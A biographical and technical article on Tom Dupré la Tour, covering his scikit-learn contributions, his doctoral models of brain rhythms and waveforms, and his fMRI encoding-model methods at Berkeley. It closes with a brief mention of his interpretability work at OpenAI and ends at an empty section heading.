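# Tom Dupré la Tour: from neural signal processing to interpretability at OpenAI

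## Who is Tom Dupré la Tour, and how did he come to OpenAI?

Tom Dupré la Tour is a research scientist at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a language model as it processes text. He trained in signal processing and spent about eight years building statistical methods for brain recordings before he moved to AI. Outside neuroscience, people mostly encounter his work through scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning that includes several algorithms he wrote, and through OpenAI's 2024 research on sparse autoencoders, which he co-authored. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input) using only a few of the network's very many units at a time. OpenAI used the method to break down GPT-4's activations into 16 million units. The programmer Simon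 Willison compared this result with a similar one that Anthropic had announced a few weeks earlier.

### Education and posts

Dupré la Tour graduated from the École polytechnique, near Paris, in 2013 and from EPFL in Lausanne in 2015. His résumé lists two internships from those years. One was three months in Orsay on a way of computing with random streams of bits, and the other was six months at DxO Labs, a photographic software company, on removing motion blur from pictures. He worked on "blind" deblurring, in which the software has to work out both the sharp picture and the shape of the blur. During his doctorate, he worked on a similar problem in brain signals, in which the researcher knows neither the shape of a recurring waveform nor when it occurs.

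He began his doctorate in 2015 at Télécom ParisTech, an engineering school in Paris, under Alexandre Gramfort and Yves Grenier. He defended his thesis on non-linear models of neural signals in 2018, and it won a French national prize. Gramfort worked on both brain imaging and software, as did Dupré la Tour in his own career. Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Coauthors Scikit-learn* (2019) profiles Gramfort as a co-author of the library and a researcher in statistical methods for imaging brain function.

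In 2019 Dupré la Tour moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher with the neuroscientist Jack Gallant. He worked mostly on encoding models, which predict brain activity from a description of what a person sees, hears or does, and he developed a software library, himalaya, to fit them quickly. He also used neural networks to sort neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, into types.

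He joined OpenAI sometime between 2023 and early 2024, but the exact date is not public. His résumé, which dates from about 2023, still gave Berkeley as his current post. On 12 March 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed the previous July to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, presented *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024), a tool for finding out which components of a small language model produce a given behaviour. Its eleven named contributors include Dupré la Tour. The tool already relied on sparse autoencoders, so he was working alongside that line of research some months before OpenAI published its GPT-4 result. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in its OpenAI Safety Team stream as a research scientist in interpretability at OpenAI.

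### Three ways of recording a brain

His doctoral and postdoctoral work used different instruments, and the instruments explain much of the difference in method.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that electric currents in the brain produce outside the head. A scanner typically has about 300 sensors and can sample each of them a thousand times a second, so it tracks fast rhythms well. It locates them poorly because many different arrangements of current inside the head would produce nearly the same field outside it, and researchers have to add assumptions to choose among them.

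Electrodes placed on or in the brain avoid that problem. In electrocorticography, surgeons lay a grid of electrodes on the brain's surface, usually in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. Finer electrodes inside the tissue can pick up single neurons. The timing is as good as in MEG and the location is known to within millimetres or better, but the recording covers only the places that have an electrode.

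Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. It covers the whole brain in voxels, small cubes of tissue often two or three millimetres across. The blood response peaks around five seconds after the neurons fire, and a scanner usually takes one image every second or two, so fMRI is too slow to detect an oscillation at ten cycles per second. An fMRI experiment yields tens of thousands of slow signals, one per voxel, while MEG or an electrode grid yields a few hundred fast ones. The slow signals suit regression, repeated for every voxel, rather than the models of rhythm and waveform that fast signals need.

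### Penalised regression and sparse coding

Linear regression predicts a measurement as a weighted sum of inputs and chooses the weights that make the squared error smallest. With many inputs and few measurements, the weights start to fit noise. Penalised regression adds a charge for large weights:

minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + λ · penalty(b)

Here y holds the measurements, X the inputs and b the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, while the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values.

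The lasso can set small weights to zero, which drops those inputs from the model, while ridge regression only shrinks them. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to unit length, λ is 1, and ordinary regression gives weights of 3 and 0.4. Ridge regression divides every weight by 1 + λ, which leaves 1.5 and 0.2. The lasso subtracts λ/2 from the size of every weight and stops at zero, which leaves 2.5 and 0.

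Sparse coding applies the absolute-value penalty to a harder problem, in which the inputs are also unknown. It describes each example x as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set learned from the data, so that x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns and z holds the weight of each. An algorithm looks for the D and z that minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λΣ|z| over many examples. It usually alternates between finding z with the patterns fixed, which is a lasso problem, and finding the patterns with z fixed, which is close to ordinary regression. The size of the patterns must be limited, because otherwise the algorithm could shrink the penalty by using large patterns with tiny weights. The set may hold more patterns than x has numbers, because each x uses only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the idea famous in neuroscience in 1996 by applying it to photographs of nature. The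 patterns it learned were small oriented edges, much like those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to.

### Work on scikit-learn

Dupré la Tour was a core developer of scikit-learn from 2015 to 2022, mostly during his doctorate and his time at Berkeley. Core developers review and merge other people's code as well as writing their own. According to scikit-learn's list of funders, Télécom ParisTech paid for his work on the library in 2015. In his résumé, he quotes Gaël Varoquaux, one of the project's leaders, as saying that he had the "fastest promotion ever to the core developer team".

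According to the release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 0.17* (November 2015), Dupré la Tour and Danny Sullivan wrote a solver called stochastic average gradient for ridge and logistic regression. Ordinary gradient descent goes through the whole dataset before each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example per step, which takes little computation but gives a noisy direction. Stochastic average gradient also computes one new gradient per step, but it stores the last gradient from every other example and moves along the average. With a million examples, each step takes about a millionth of the computation of a full pass and still draws on all the data. In the same release, Dupré la Tour added a loader for a standard collection of news articles and fixed faults in how ridge and logistic regression handled particular kinds of data.

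His later changes include a tolerance setting, added in 2017, that lets several models trained by stochastic gradient descent stop training once progress stalls. These models previously ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, whether or not they had finished learning. He also wrote a tool with Henry Lin that divides a continuous quantity, such as age, into bands. Both their names are in the source file.

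His largest design change to scikit-learn concerned the search for nearest neighbours. Many algorithms begin by finding the points closest to each data point, then use them to classify the point, group it with others, or place it on a map. Scikit-learn's code repeated the settings for this search in many classes. In *Scikit-learn's Transformers*, a talk at the PyParis conference on 14 November, Dupré la Tour (2018) proposed making the search a separate step that outputs a sparse graph, a table with entries only for pairs of neighbours. Users could then store and reuse the graph, or build it with a faster search from another library.

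He illustrated the gain with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. It took 80.0 seconds with its built-in search and 79.8 with the new separate step, so separating the search did not slow it down. With Annoy, Spotify's library for approximate search, the time fell to 46.2 seconds. These are single timings from a slide, and the saving comes from accepting approximate neighbours, but the built-in code had given t-SNE users no simple way to trade accuracy for speed. scikit-learn released the change in December 2019. The release notes credit him with the two new search tools, and him and Kumar Ashutosh with making the existing algorithms accept the graphs.

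### Non-negative matrix factorisation

The solvers he wrote for non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are the closest of his scikit-learn contributions to sparse coding. NMF approximates a table X that has no negative entries as the product WH of two smaller tables, which also have no negative entries. If X counts how often words occur in documents, each row of H is a topic and each row of W gives the amount of each topic in a document. Because no entry is negative, topics can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them readable.

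In an example with three words and two topics, the sport topic is (2, 1, 0), meaning two uses of "goal", one of "rule" and none of "judge". The law topic is (0, 1, 2).

| Document | goal | rule | judge | Amount of sport | Amount of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The word counts form X, the last two columns form W, and the two topics form H. Document C is twice the sport topic plus once the law topic: (4, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2). In practice, the software is given only the counts and has to find both W and H.

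For the 2015 release, Dupré la Tour and Mathieu Blondel wrote a solver that uses coordinate descent, which changes one entry at a time and keeps the rest fixed. The squared error is then a parabola in that entry, so the solver can set the entry directly to its value at the lowest point, or to zero if that value is negative. For document C, with the topics known and both amounts starting at zero, the best amount of sport is (4×2 + 3×1) / (2² + 1²) = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times the sport topic leaves (−0.4, 0.8, 2), and the best amount of law for that remainder is (0.8×1 + 2×2) / 5 = 0.96. A second round gives 2.008 and 0.998, already close to the true 2 and 1. For a document with counts (4, 1, 0), the amount of sport is 1.8 and the best amount of law would be −0.16, so the solver sets the amount of law to 0.

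When the topics are unknown too, the solver alternates between updating W with H fixed and updating H with W fixed. The error never rises from one step to the next, though the answer can depend on the starting point. Users can add the squared and absolute-value penalties described above, and an absolute-value penalty on W makes the method a non-negative form of sparse coding. In its release announcement, scikit-learn called the solver "much faster" but gave no figure. The solver replaced an older method. *Non-negative matrix factorization*, the source file for this part of the library, by Niculae, Buitinck and colleagues, traces that older method to Chih-Jen Lin of National Taiwan University.

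Two years later Dupré la Tour added a second solver, for which scikit-learn's *Release history* (2017) credits him alone. The solver multiplies each entry by a ratio of positive numbers, so an entry that starts positive stays positive without any correction. If document C starts with an amount of 1 for each topic, the first update changes the amounts to 1.83 and 1.17, and the second changes them to 1.95 and 1.07. The solver is slower than coordinate descent on this example, and an entry that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

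In return, the multiplicative solver lets users choose how to measure error. Suppose a model predicts 2 where the data show 1, and 200 where the data show 100. Under squared error, the second mistake counts 10,000 times as much as the first. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for counts, it counts 100 times as much. Under the Itakura–Saito divergence, the two count the same, because that measure depends only on the ratio of prediction to data. This suits sound recordings, in which a quiet note may matter as much as a loud one.

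### Other software

Dupré la Tour had a much smaller part in MNE-Python, a package for analysing MEG and related recordings. Gramfort (2018) listed him among 40 contributors of code or documentation in *MNE-Python 0.17*, the November 2018 release announcement. MNE-Python's list of changes, *Version 0.17 (2018-11-19)* (2018), doesn't credit him with any specific change, so his contribution was probably minor.

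On his GitHub page, TomDLT, he features other projects more prominently. They include pycortex, which draws fMRI data on a map of the brain's surface, and benchopt, which compares optimisation algorithms. He co-authored the 2022 paper on benchopt. Another project, alphacsc, learns recurring waveforms from time series and grew out of his doctoral research.

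## What did his doctoral work add to the study of brain signals?

Neuroscientists usually describe the rhythms in a brain recording by splitting it into frequency bands, such as alpha (8 to 12 hertz, or cycles per second) and gamma (30 to 90 Hz). In his thesis, *Non-linear models for neurophysiological time series*, defended in November 2018, Dupré la Tour argued that this practice can misrepresent the signal, and he developed two kinds of model to improve on it. Driven autoregressive (DAR) models describe how the whole spectrum of a signal changes with a slow rhythm. Convolutional sparse coding learns the shapes of recurring waves from the recording itself.

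### Phase-amplitude coupling and the filtering problem

In phase-amplitude coupling, the strength of a fast oscillation varies with the phase of a slow one, meaning where the slow wave is in its cycle. In one recording from a rodent's striatum, a region deep in the brain, an oscillation of about 80 Hz strengthens at every peak of a 3 Hz wave. Researchers have reported such coupling during memory tasks and speech perception. Some think it helps distant brain regions communicate, because slow waves can spread farther than fast ones.

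The usual way to measure this coupling is to filter the recording around a slow frequency and again around a fast one, extract the phase of the slow part and the amplitude of the fast part, and compute how strongly the two are related. An index that Ryan Canolty and colleagues introduced in 2006 treats each moment as an arrow whose length is the fast amplitude and whose direction is the slow phase, then averages the arrows. Suppose the fast amplitude is 2 at the peak of the slow wave, 1 at the trough and 1.5 halfway between them on either side. The two halfway arrows cancel, the peak and trough arrows leave 1, and the average over four arrows is 0.25. Without coupling, all the arrows cancel and the index is zero.

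Filtering can destroy the effect before anyone measures it. An 80 Hz oscillation whose strength varies three times a second is mathematically the same as three steady oscillations added together:

(1 + m cos 2π3t) · cos 2π80t = cos 2π80t + (m/2) cos 2π77t + (m/2) cos 2π83t

Here m is the depth of the modulation, and it appears only in the parts at 77 and 83 Hz. A filter centred on 80 Hz with a total width under 6 Hz removes both, leaving a steady oscillation and an index of zero. In general, the filter has to be wider than twice the slow frequency.

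Researchers often test many pairs of frequencies and plot the results on a grid, where the filter's width affects which couplings appear. With a fixed width of 14 Hz, the grid cannot show coupling to any slow rhythm above 7 Hz. If the width is a tenth of the fast frequency, coupling to a 3 Hz rhythm disappears for all fast frequencies below 60 Hz. Very wide filters are also a problem because the Hilbert transform, the standard way to calculate amplitude and phase, is only meaningful for signals close to a sine wave.

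Dupré la Tour's more basic objection was that these indices do not measure how well anything fits the data. A researcher choosing between two filters can only compare how much coupling each one produces, and choosing the larger value favours the result the researcher hoped to find.

### How a DAR model works

An ordinary autoregressive model predicts each value of a signal y from its last p values:

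y(t) = −a₁y(t−1) − a₂y(t−2) − … − aₚy(t−p) + ε(t)

The term ε(t) is the unpredictable remainder, with variance σ². The coefficients also determine the signal's spectrum, its power at each frequency f:

power(f) = σ² / |1 + Σᵢ aᵢ e^(−2πjfi)|²

where f is in cycles per sample and j is the square root of −1. For example, if a recording has 320 samples a second, one cycle at 80 Hz lasts four samples. The value from two samples ago was half a cycle earlier and tends to have the opposite sign, so a simple model of the rhythm is y(t) = −a·y(t−2) + ε(t). Its power at 80 Hz works out at σ²/(1 − a)², or 4σ² when a is 0.5.

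A DAR model lets the coefficients change with a second signal x, called the driver, which here is the slow rhythm. Each coefficient is a polynomial in the driver:

aᵢ(x) = Σₖ aᵢₖ xᵏ

Suppose that a = 0.5 + 0.3x, where x is 1 at the peak of the slow wave and −1 at its trough. Then a is 0.8 at the peak, where the power at 80 Hz is 25σ², and 0.2 at the trough, where the power is about 1.6σ², a sixteenfold difference. The model gives the whole spectrum for every value of the driver, so the researcher doesn't have to filter the fast rhythm. The logarithm of σ is also a polynomial in x, so the overall power can vary.

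The polynomial form came from his supervisor Yves Grenier. Dupré la Tour developed ways to fit it and adapted it to brain recordings. Fitting is quick because the equation is linear in the unknown numbers aᵢₖ, so the software can multiply powers of x by past values of y and use the products as inputs to a linear regression. With 17 past values and a quadratic polynomial, fitting a recording of 600,000 samples, about half an hour of data, took 0.28 seconds. He also added a second copy of the filtered driver, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so that the model could find fast bursts at any point in the slow cycle. A single driver has the same value on the way up as on the way down, so it can't tell the two apart.

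Because the model assigns a probability to the data, researchers can compare different versions of it. If the remainder follows a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is

log L = −Σₜ [ε(t)²/(2σ(t)²) + log σ(t)] + constant

The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises a model that fits only if the noise is assumed to be large. A more complicated model always does at least as well on the data used to fit it, so Dupré la Tour computed the likelihood on a held-out part of the recording. An ordinary autoregressive model is a DAR model with constant coefficients, so if the driven version predicts the held-out data better, the spectrum changes with the driver.

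The coefficients can take values that make the model unstable. In the example above, a driver value of 2 makes a equal to 1.1, and each disturbance then comes back 10% larger every two samples. To prevent this, he used an equivalent set of coefficients, kᵢ. The model is stable at a given moment exactly when every kᵢ lies between −1 and 1. He made log((1 + kᵢ)/(1 − kᵢ)) a polynomial in the driver, because this quantity can take any value and still convert back to a kᵢ between −1 and 1.

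A model that is stable at each moment can still be unstable overall, because alternating between two stable states can produce instability. The thesis derives a further condition, that the driver must change slowly enough. The stable version gave almost the same spectra as the simpler one but took 2.04 seconds to fit instead of 0.28, so he used the simpler one to analyse recordings. Instability matters mainly when someone uses a fitted model to generate new signals.

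### Results on rodent and human recordings

In *Non-linear auto-regressive models for cross-frequency coupling in neural time series*, which appeared in 2017 in the journal PLOS Computational Biology, Dupré la Tour, Tallot and colleagues applied the method to three recordings from electrodes in or on the brain: 1,800 seconds from a rodent's striatum, 100 seconds from a rodent's hippocampus during sleep, and 730 seconds from a person's auditory cortex. The coupling centred on about 80 Hz in the striatum and 125 Hz in the hippocampus. In the human recording it spread over all the fast frequencies, peaking near 20 Hz. Three older methods gave similar maps of these long recordings.

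The method still needs a filter to extract the slow rhythm, and the held-out likelihood also helped to choose it. In all three recordings the best filter was 3.2 Hz wide, while researchers typically use about 0.4 Hz. In the striatum, the slow wave extracted with the wide filter followed the raw signal closely, unlike the one from the narrow filter. In simulations in the thesis, the procedure recovered the correct width when the true driver was narrow, so it probably does not simply prefer wide filters. The slow rhythms were therefore probably less regular than the usual analysis assumes. In all three recordings, a model that used both the phase and the amplitude of the slow wave also predicted held-out data better than one that used phase alone.

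Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested four methods on short signals. They simulated coupling between 3 Hz and 50 Hz and checked whether each method could identify that pair of frequencies, with 200 simulations each for signals of 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The DAR model found the right pair even with 2 seconds of signal, when two of the older methods often missed it. A third older method, based on regression, also did well, so the advantage is shared by models with few parameters in general. In a real experiment, the length of signal needed would depend on the noise.

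The study also estimated whether the slow rhythm leads or follows the fast one. The researchers shifted the driver in time and kept the delay that gave the highest likelihood. To cancel most of the bias from filtering, they did this on the recording played both forwards and backwards and added the two log-likelihoods. They could distinguish a delay from a phase shift only because the slow rhythm's frequency varies. A quarter of a cycle lasts 83 milliseconds at 3 Hz and 63 milliseconds at 4 Hz, while a delay stays the same.

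In the hippocampus, the slow rhythm came before the changes in the fast one. In the striatum and the human auditory cortex, the changes in the fast rhythm came first. This timing does not establish that one rhythm causes the other, since a third process could drive both with different lags. Each region also had only one recording, so the order may differ in other animals or people.

### When DAR models fail

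The main assumptions of DAR models are that the researcher already knows the driver and that its relation to the spectrum stays the same throughout the recording. The driver must also vary slowly. When Dupré la Tour simulated signals from DAR models with very fast drivers, a standard criterion for model choice selected an ordinary autoregressive model, even though he had supplied the true driver.

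He tried to relax the first requirement by learning the driver's filter from the data. This clearly improved predictions for the human recording and slightly improved them for the striatum, but made them worse for the hippocampus, probably because of overfitting. In another experiment, he used the loudness of speech as the driver for 32 electrodes on a person's brain. The DAR model beat an ordinary autoregressive model only at electrodes over the auditory cortex, as one would hope. But a driver that only marked speech or silence worked just as well, so the model was picking up little more than whether there was sound.

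A more serious problem is that sharp waves can produce false coupling. A sharp wave contains high frequencies at each of its edges, just as a click contains high notes. When Dupré la Tour simulated a train of spikes at 10 Hz with background noise, his method and all three older ones detected significant coupling, although the signal contained no separate fast oscillation. Avoiding filters on the fast rhythm does not help, because the high frequencies really are in the signal. He noted that such sharp waves may still matter medically, since other researchers had linked them to Parkinson's disease, but his model cannot distinguish them from a separate fast oscillation coupled to a slow one.

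### Learning the shape of brain waves

The last chapter of the thesis is about the shape of brain waves. The alpha and mu rhythms both peak near 10 Hz, but alpha looks roughly like a sine wave while mu has sharp, comb-like arches. In a spectrum, an arched wave is broken into several sine waves, so one rhythm can look like several. The neurologist Herbert Jasper warned of this "Fourier fallacy" in 1948.

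Convolutional sparse coding applies sparse coding to a time series and lets each learned waveform occur at any moment. Ordinary sparse coding would cut the recording into windows and might learn the same wave several times, once for each position in the window. The convolutional version describes the signal x as a sum of waveforms dₖ, each combined with a list of activations zₖ that gives when the waveform occurs and how strongly. It solves:

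minimise ½‖x − Σₖ zₖ ∗ dₖ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖zₖ‖₁

with every zₖ ≥ 0 and every ‖dₖ‖ ≤ 1. The star means convolution, which places a scaled copy of the waveform at each activation and adds up the copies. For instance, take the waveform (1, 3, −2), leaving aside the limit on its size, with an activation of 1 at the second sample and 2 at the fourth. The copies overlap at the fourth sample, where −2 and 2 cancel, and the signal is (0, 1, 3, 0, 6, −4).

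The penalty on the activations is needed because there are more unknowns than measurements. Without it, a "waveform" made of a single spike could reproduce any signal perfectly, with activations that just copied the signal. Roger Grosse and colleagues had introduced this formulation for sound in 2007. Dupré la Tour and his co-authors required the activations to be positive, so that a wave always appears the same way up, and developed faster ways to solve the problem.

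### Coping with artefacts

Movement, blinks and loose electrodes cause large disturbances in brain recordings. Squared error gives these so much weight that the software may use its waveforms to describe these artefacts. *Learning the Morphology of Brain Signals Using Alpha-Stable Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Jas, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2017), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, models the noise with alpha-stable distributions instead of a normal distribution. The noise is normal when the parameter α is 2, and lower values make large disturbances more likely.

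These distributions usually have no simple formula, but the algorithm can treat the noise at each moment as normally distributed with its own random variance. It estimates these variances by random sampling, gives a low weight to moments where the variance seems high, and learns waveforms from the weighted data. Repeating these steps gradually reduces the influence of artefacts.

The researchers tried the new method on a recording from a rodent's striatum. Once they had removed the artefacts by hand, ordinary convolutional sparse coding learned waveforms in which 80 Hz ripples rode on a 3 Hz wave, the same phase-amplitude coupling that DAR models detect. With the artefacts left in, the ordinary method failed, but the new one, with α = 1.2, still found the ripples. The researchers compared the results by eye, and only on this recording. Dupré la Tour explained in the thesis that if all the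 weights start equal, the first waveforms are often artefacts and the new method has no advantage. On another recording, from a rat's cortex, ordinary convolutional sparse coding learned the shape of epilepsy-like spikes without starting from an example.

### One waveform, one spatial pattern

In MEG, a source's signal reaches all the sensors at practically the same time, so each sensor picks up the same wave at a different strength. Dupré la Tour, Moreau and colleagues built this into their model in *Multivariate Convolutional Sparse Coding for Electromagnetic Brain Signals* (NeurIPS 2018) by writing each pattern as D = uvᵀ, where u gives the strength at each sensor and v gives the shape over time. With this rank-1 constraint, a pattern covering 200 sensors and 150 time samples needs 200 + 150 = 350 numbers instead of 30,000.

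The constraint also helps separate waves that overlap in time, as long as they have different spatial patterns. In a simulation with two waveforms, a square and a triangle, the model recovered very noisy shapes from one channel and accurate ones from five.

To speed up the computation, the researchers used a method that Thomas Moreau and colleagues had recently developed. It divides the recording into short segments and visits them in turn, each time changing the one activation in the segment that is furthest from its best value. The researchers' speed test had 134,700 time points and eight waveforms of 128 samples, which gave about 1.08 million possible activations per signal. Searching all of them before each change would be slow, but each segment holds only about 2,000. The method was faster than earlier solvers when the penalty was strong and few activations were needed, but it lost much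 of this advantage when the penalty was weak. Computing time grew more slowly than the number of channels, which makes the method usable with a full scanner.

The main test on real data used an MEG recording, with 204 channels and 103 six-second trials, of a person receiving electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm. Without any information about brain rhythms, the model learned a mu-shaped wave with power at about 9 Hz and 18 Hz. The 18 Hz power comes from the wave's arched shape, though a conventional analysis might have taken it for a separate beta rhythm. Since each waveform has one spatial pattern, the researchers could also estimate where the wave came from. They placed it in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, using a single-source model that accounted for 59.3% of the pattern. That is a plausible location for a mu rhythm, although the imperfect fit means other sources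 may have contributed.

In a second MEG recording, the model learned waveforms for heartbeats and eye blinks, as well as a 30 Hz wave that seemed to come from the parietal lobe. Dupré la Tour suggests in his thesis that this wave was a motor rhythm, because the person had to press a button during the experiment, but he arrived at this interpretation after seeing the result.

### Software, prize and later use

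Dupré la Tour was the only student working on the DAR models. The work on waveforms was more collaborative, with Mainak Jas as first author of the 2017 paper and Dupré la Tour and Moreau contributing equally to the 2018 paper. The software for both projects is public. The package pactools contains the DAR models and tools for measuring phase-amplitude coupling, and alphacsc contains the methods for learning waveforms.

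The thesis won the "Signal, Images, Vision" prize from three French academic bodies, Club EEA, GdR Isis and GRETSI. In his slides for the prize, also titled *Non-linear models for neurophysiological time series*, Dupré la Tour traces the driven model to work Grenier published in 1983.

The 2018 paper limited the complexity of the waveforms. Other researchers have since explored different constraints. *Tensor Convolutional Sparse Coding with Low-Rank activations, an application to EEG analysis* (2020) proposes a model for multidimensional signals that limits the complexity of the activations instead.

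Allain (2022) used alphacsc in *DriPP* to study how the brain responds to sights and sounds. The software first learned 40 waveforms from an MEG recording without being told when the stimuli occurred. A second model then estimated whether each waveform became more frequent after a stimulus. One waveform tended to follow visual stimuli, with an average delay of 187 milliseconds, while heartbeats and blinks had no link to the stimuli. This supports the idea that the learned waveforms correspond to real events in the brain, although the evidence is not fully independent, because Allain's supervisors, Gramfort and Moreau, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

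## What did he build at Berkeley to model fMRI data?

Dupré la Tour's thesis included a small experiment that used the loudness of speech to help model activity recorded by electrodes on a person's brain. At Berkeley he worked on a much larger version of that problem in Jack Gallant's laboratory, which scans people while they watch films or listen to stories to work out which properties of the film or story each part of the brain responds to. He developed faster ways to fit models that combine many descriptions of the same film or story, explained why such models predict well, and wrote software and tutorials so that other researchers could use them.

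### How a voxelwise encoding model works

In a voxelwise encoding model, each voxel has its own regression. In a March talk, *Feature-space selection in voxelwise encoding models with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour (2021) described an example dataset with 80,000 voxels and 3,600 time points, which is two hours of scanning at one image every two seconds.

The researchers first turn the film into numbers. Gallant Lab's tutorial notebook, *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with both WordNet and motion-energy features*, describes a set of short silent clips in two ways, each called a feature space. The motion-energy space has 6,555 numbers that measure patterns and movement in each part of the screen. The WordNet space, named after a dictionary database, has 1,705 labels for objects and actions, which people assigned by hand to every two seconds of film.

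Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, the regression uses four copies of every feature, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. It learns a weight for each copy, so the shape of the blood response can differ from voxel to voxel. With both feature spaces, each voxel has 33,040 weights to learn from only 3,600 time points. Without a penalty on large weights, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the recording perfectly, and most of them would fail on new clips.

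The researchers therefore score the model on clips that they did not use to fit it:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the recorded activity, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of y. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. No model reaches 1 in practice, because part of the signal is noise. To estimate how much a model could explain, the laboratory showed the test clips ten times and measured how much of each voxel's activity repeated. For the person whose data the notebook uses, the repeatable part exceeded 10% of the variance in only 6,849 of 84,038 voxels.

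The regression is linear on purpose, so it can predict a brain region's activity only if the features represent the relevant information fairly directly. A sufficiently flexible model could predict the activity of a region that responds to faces from pixels alone, because a picture's pixels contain all the information about which objects it shows.

### Why one penalty is not enough

Each feature space represents a hypothesis about what a voxel responds to. The simplest way to compare several is to fit each one separately and see which predicts best, but this can mislead because the properties of real films are correlated. For example, a model based only on WordNet labels also predicts activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple patterns, because certain objects tend to appear with certain kinds of movement. Choosing only the best-predicting feature space also misses voxels that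 respond to both objects and movement.

Fitting all the feature spaces together addresses both problems, but ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty to all of them. The best penalty depends on how many features a space has, how correlated they are and how well they predict. Banded ridge regression gives each feature space its own penalty:

minimise ‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

where Xᵢ holds the features of space i, bᵢ their weights and λᵢ the penalty. As an example, take two feature spaces with one feature each. The features are uncorrelated and have unit length, and their dot products with y, which measure how closely they follow the voxel's activity, are 2 and 0.2. Each weight is then the dot product divided by 1 + λ. A shared penalty of 1 gives weights of 1.0 and 0.1, which halves the useful feature's weight and still leaves some of the weak one. Penalties of 0.1 and 100 give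 about 1.82 and 0.002, so the weak feature practically disappears.

The software chooses the penalties by cross-validation. It leaves out one ten-minute run of the scan at a time, fits the model to the others, and keeps the penalties that best predict the missing runs. If the weak feature only reflects noise, including it makes those predictions worse, so the software chooses a high penalty for it. Each voxel gets its own penalties, so a feature space can contribute to the predictions in one part of the brain but not in another.

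Anwar Nunez-Elizalde, Alexander Huth and Gallant, not Dupré la Tour, introduced this method to the field in 2019, as a special case of a much older technique called Tikhonov regression. *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors*, Gallant Lab's summary of their paper, reports substantially better predictions when combining feature spaces. Statisticians have also proposed the same model several times under other names.

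### How the method selects feature spaces

The 2019 paper showed that banded ridge regression could separate motion from meaning in the visual system, but did not describe the selection of feature spaces that made this possible. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) began by studying this selection in simulations with three feature spaces. When one space was useless, ordinary ridge regression fitted its noise and predicted less well, while the banded version ignored that space. When one space was a subset of another, the banded version dropped the smaller one. When two were identical, it kept either or both, varying between repetitions, because all the options predicted equally well. Researchers therefore can't infer much from which of two very similar feature spaces the method keeps.

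The main test on real data used a recording of one person watching short films with sound. The researchers described the films with 22 feature spaces, including motion, objects, speech sounds and word meanings. Banded ridge regression predicted new data better than ordinary ridge regression using all 22 spaces together, and better than a model using only the best single space for each voxel. The gain was largest in voxels where predictions were already good. The paper plots the gain for every voxel instead of giving an average.

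To count how many feature spaces a voxel's model effectively used, the researchers computed exp(−Σρᵢ log ρᵢ), where ρᵢ is each space's share of the explained variance. Two equal shares give 2, while shares of 80% and 20% give 1.65. In the better-predicted voxels, ordinary ridge regression mostly used between 2.4 and 10.3 feature spaces, and banded ridge regression between 1.0 and 3.7. Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue that selecting fewer feature spaces partly explains banded ridge regression's better predictions, but their comparison cannot separate this effect from the benefit of giving the remaining spaces more suitable penalties.

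The paper also relates banded ridge regression to other methods that select groups of features. The closest is the squared group lasso, which penalises the square of the summed sizes of the groups' weights. The two are almost equivalent, but the squared group lasso sets the balance between groups on the data used for fitting, while banded ridge regression uses held-out runs.

### Dividing up the explained variance

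A joint model gives one score, and the researcher wants to know how much each feature space contributed. The usual method in fMRI, variance partitioning, fits a model to every combination of feature spaces. For 22 spaces that would take 4,194,303 models. The 2022 paper instead adapted an older measure so that it works with penalties and on held-out data:

R²ᵢ = Σₜ ŷᵢ(t)·(2y(t) − ŷ(t)) / Σₜ y(t)²

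Here ŷᵢ is the part of the prediction that comes from space i, and y has a mean of zero. The shares add up to the full R². In the earlier example, if Σy² is 5 and the held-out data have the same dot products, the strong feature explains 79% of the variance and the weak one about 0.02%.

The shares can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, if u and v are uncorrelated signals of unit length and a voxel's activity is exactly v, the features u − v and −u + 2v add up to a perfect prediction, but their shares are −100% and 200%. In the recording with 22 feature spaces, the negative shares were tiny and the researchers set them to zero.

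Dupré la Tour also used the measure to compare the visual system with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The feature spaces were the activations of seven of its layers while it processed the film clips. Many earlier studies had assigned each voxel to the layer that predicted it best, and found that early layers matched early visual areas. But neighbouring layers predict almost equally well, so a little noise can change which one predicts best. He instead averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its layer's share of the explained variance, so a voxel with 75% from layer 2 and 25% from layer 3 gets 2.25. This gave a smoother map across the cortex. Ordinary ridge regression also gave a smooth map, but it used nearly all the layers everywhere and so pulled the values towards the middle.

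### Fitting 80,000 models quickly

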